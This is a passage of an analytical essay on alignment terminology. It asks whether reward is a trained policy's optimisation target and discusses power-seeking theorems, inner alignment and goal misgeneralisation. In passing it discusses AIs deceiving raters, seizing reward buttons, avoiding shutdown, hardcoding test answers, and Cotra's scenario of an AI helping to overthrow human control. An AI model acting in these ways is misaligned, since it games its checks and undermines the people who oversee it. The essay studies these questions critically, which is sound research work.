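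The sentence doesn't specify what is doing the optimising. If the optimiser is a policy that is optimal for the proxy, the theorem is relevant. If it is a training algorithm, someone would first have to show that training gets close to an optimal policy in the situations that matter. The word "might" keeps the sentence defensible, but the citation makes it look better supported than it is.

Turner reasoned similarly before he changed his mind about the theorem's relevance. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, he argued that maximising an objective was an unnatural way to think about building safe AI, and said that this argument relied on his paper about optimal policies. He described an AI that considers a range of outcomes: "you give it a rule and it figures out which outcome is best". Such an AI is optimising for something, but the theorem covers any optimal policy, even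 one that considers no outcomes. It doesn't cover a planner that considers many outcomes and chooses badly.

Thorstad argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges, but the earlier informal argument from Bostrom and others doesn't need a theorem. An agent planning towards almost any goal has reason to stay switched on, because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The agent does have to plan, though not necessarily perfectly, towards something that being switched off would prevent.

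The inference should therefore be that if a trained system plans towards lasting goals, gaining power would help with many of them, and a capable planner may notice this. Researchers still have to find out whether a given system plans in this way, because its designers' use of reward doesn't show whether it does.

### A reward that is safe to maximise

Suppose a company trains a model to write fiction and announces that its loss function is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. Turner asks what this would mean, and suggests three possibilities:

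- A model can achieve a low loss only by actually writing a good novel.
- In some mathematical idealisation, only text from good novels achieves the lowest possible loss.
- Training with this loss function, in this set-up, produces a model that will write good novels when prompted.

The last is what the company wants. The others are about what is optimal for the loss function, and they could be true even if training produced a model that wrote nothing worth reading. Conversely, training with a crude loss function might produce a model that writes excellent novels if it had already learned a lot about fiction.

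People who want to make AI safe often concentrate on what would be optimal. Turner quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that "the loss function doesn't capture what you really want", since an AI could score highest by deceiving its raters or seizing a reward button. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect loss function would make alignment easier but not easy, because training might still produce a different goal, so he does not go as far as equating safety with a reward that is safe to maximise. That would be a mistake because it assumes that the system maximises reward, and all we know about most trained policies is that reward shaped them.

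In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, just as the designer rewards a robot for touching trash.

As a compromise, Christiano has proposed treating such rewards as hints, which the learning algorithm follows early in training and gradually gives up in favour of the real reward function. Turner does not object to rewarding intermediate steps, but he is uncomfortable with the idea that any reward function embodies the goal.

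If part of a system searches for high scores, as in best-of-n sampling, the score needs to be safe to maximise, at least as far as the search can go. Better graders can also help ordinary training, because they strengthen bad behaviour less often. Turner accepts that making the loss function represent what people want could be the best use of additional research, but he objects that people assume this without checking.

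More accurately, the requirement is that training should produce a system that behaves safely. Using a reward that is safe to maximise is one way to pursue this, but it is necessary only if something will maximise the reward.

### Wrong behaviour and wrong goals

When a trained agent fails to get reward in a new situation, people may too readily conclude that it has learned a goal of its own. One participant in an online discussion of inner alignment reasoned that doing a task well is already, in a way, optimising for it, so he found it hard to imagine an error in a new situation that wouldn't be a case of inner misalignment.

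Another participant replied that an AI can do well either by remembering which actions worked in similar situations or by predicting the consequences of each action and ranking them. As with the maze policy that walked into walls, a low score in a new maze shows only that the AI isn't optimal for the reward there. To say that it has a misaligned goal, you need evidence that it is optimising for something.

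The word "misaligned" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a departure from the reward function or from what the designers want. A coding model that refuses to hardcode answers to a faulty test would get less reward than it could have, but it would probably be doing what its designers want.

The meaning of "inner alignment" has also shifted. Hubinger and colleagues used it for trained systems that are themselves optimisers, but people now often use it for any failure to generalise as intended. Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, warns in *The alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AI, that he uses the term differently again. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a process like evolution, which builds a mind from scratch. Byrnes applies "inner" and "outer" to a different account of how brain-like AI might be developed, and the details differ.

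It would be more accurate to report what the system did. A system that walks into walls and one that goes efficiently to the top right corner can both score low, but only going to the corner is good evidence of a wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation does occur, as the CoinRun agents showed.

### "Not by definition"

Turner claims that reward is not by definition the optimisation target. He means that the definition of reinforcement learning does not determine what a trained policy pursues, but a reader could easily take him to mean that, by definition, no trained policy pursues reward. The two readings differ only in whether "not" applies to "by definition" or to "the target".

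Something like the second reading turns up in discussion. One commenter doubted that anybody seriously expects an AI to care about reward itself, just as nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes, though he allowed that some people might expect this of an AI. Another replied that the idea seemed quite plausible, since many people would try stimulating their own reward systems if they could do so reliably.

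The analogy with evolution shows only that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a goal that matches it. You would need evidence about what models pursue to conclude that no model will care about reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* calls Turner's claims true and important, but narrows them to what reinforcement learning doesn't *necessarily* produce. The narrower claim is consistent with the experiments in which o3's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader.

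Others overstate the opposite view. One critic of Turner wrote that reward *is* the optimisation target for people and language models, and that this is why Claude games its tests. Someone asked whether any theorem or paper showed this. A model could have any of several motives for gaming a test, so the behaviour alone can't establish the claim.

### One distinction, two opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky and Turner agree that training a system on a score doesn't automatically make the score its goal. Yudkowsky finds this alarming. If developers can't choose what goal a system learns, they may get one nobody chose, and he expects most such goals to be deadly in a sufficiently powerful system.

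He also argues that training will improve a system's abilities more reliably than its goals. Training corrects a false belief because it makes the system's predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that earns full reward in every training task.

Turner uses the same distinction to reject the worry that training will produce a system that seizes control of its reward. He also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to use evolution as the precedent for AI training. Yudkowsky calls evolution the only known case of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. Turner prefers the comparison with a single human brain learning its values, which has happened billions of times. Brains differ from AI systems in many ways, but he thinks evolution differs from AI training in nearly all the same ways, and by more.

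The distinction can't settle this dispute. One reader of Yudkowsky's list noted the large difference between "it's not guaranteed to work" and "it's almost certain to fail", and asked whether the chance of failure was 0.01% or 99.99%. Turner faces a similar difficulty, because ruling out one argument for danger doesn't show that the goals a system does learn will be harmless.

Turner has claimed that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games". An AI safety researcher agreed that many terms are misleading, but replied that this is poor evidence about whether the case for danger depends on them.

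Turner and another researcher disagreed about Cotra's scenario, in which an AI called Alex learns from reward and eventually helps to overthrow human control. Turner thought that, without the word "reward", it would be hard to justify singling out the goals Cotra considers. The other researcher replied that the argument would be just as good if "thing that resulted in reinforcement" replaced "reward" throughout. He noted that Cotra discusses several possible meanings of "maximise reward", though he thought Alex was very unlikely to care about a number stored in a data centre.

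This applies McDermott's test again, with different results. The replacement usefully removes the suggestion that reward is pleasant, but it cannot show whether training favours goals that involve getting reinforcement over goals that merely correlate with getting it. Turner and Christiano also disagreed about this question, which concerns training rather than wording.

### The defence of ordinary usage

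One reply to Turner is that specialists already know what the words mean. The researcher who defended Cotra thought the terms weren't that bad once you had worked with them in a technical setting. Another commenter had met many people who predicted doom on the basis of wordplay, but said most were newcomers and the confusion was much less common among senior researchers. He attributed the confusion partly to how the field recruits, because inexperienced people explain the arguments in a hurry to people who are even newer.

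Turner's doctorate and *Superintelligence*, whose author was not a newcomer, are both counterexamples. But neither side has evidence beyond personal impressions of how common the confusion is.

A second reply is that shorthand is harmless when people understand the process behind it. One commenter says "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward" and is confident that Turner wouldn't dispute what he means by it. He suggests criticising arguments instead of language, so that when someone reaches a wrong conclusion, the critic unpacks the term and points to the faulty step. This is sensible in conversation but works less well in print, where the reader can't interrupt to ask what the author meant.

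Another commenter often says that reinforcement learning makes an AI "want to get reward". He explained that he means the AI does things that would increase the output of the *untampered* reward function. Many readers would take his phrase to include tampering with the reward, which he excludes.

Asking for an example can expose such differences without a dispute over definitions. Someone who claims that unbounded optimisation "wants to take over the world" might give the example of a powerful AI that turns everything it can into left shoes, to make as many as possible. You can then ask whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that way. The person who recommended this method said keeping track of several possible meanings takes a lot of working memory, and he can't do it when he is tired.

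The third reply is that replacement terms carry assumptions too. Turner suggests replacing "optimal" with "equilibrated under policy update operations", meaning that further updates no longer change the policy. But a policy can be equilibrated and still far from optimal, as DQN's would be if it stopped changing without ever having left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. When someone proposed the simpler word "converged", Turner objected that it made the optimal policy sound inevitable. He withdrew the objection after another commenter pointed out that, in mathematics, a process can converge to any of several end points, including bad ones.

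*Two notions of a goal* proposes "target states" for what a learned policy leads an agent to pursue and "success metric" for what the reward function outputs. The terms are clear and short, but "success metric" is a poor name for a treat that a dog gets for lifting its paws, and "target states" implies that the policy pursues something. The essay also describes an agent as typically coming to pursue its target states "as a consequence of optimizing for a success metric". This wording leaves unclear whether the agent or the learning algorithm does the optimising, so the old ambiguity remains.

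One reader worried that replacing "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" makes a sentence more precise but can also make it seem that we understand agency when we don't.

### Rewording common sentences

Writers can fix most of these sentences without new vocabulary. The right wording depends on whether they know only how a system was trained and how it scored, or also have evidence about what it pursues.

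| Common sentence | If you know only the training and the scores | If you have evidence about what it pursues |
|---|---|---|
| "The model maximises reward." | Training adjusted the model so that it would score higher. | The model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. |
| "The model is incentivised to flatter users." | The grader prefers flattery, so training will strengthen flattery when it occurs. | The model flatters users because it expects a higher score. |
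| "The program's objective is to win." | The designers rewarded wins. | The program searches for moves that lead to a win. |
| "The model hacked its reward." | The model got a high score by hardcoding the answers. | The model hardcoded the answers because it expected the grader to accept them. |
| "The agent learned the wrong goal." | The agent scored badly in the new mazes. | The agent went efficiently to the corner and ignored the cheese. |
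| "Reward is not the model's target." | Training on reward doesn't tell us what the model pursues. | The model chose to finish the task when it could have had more reward without finishing it. |

Claims about what is optimal also need to specify an environment and a reward function. For example, "it is optimal for an AI to avoid shutdown" could be rewritten as "in this environment, with this reward function, no available policy scores higher than one that avoids shutdown". This wording removes the original's apparent prediction about trained models.
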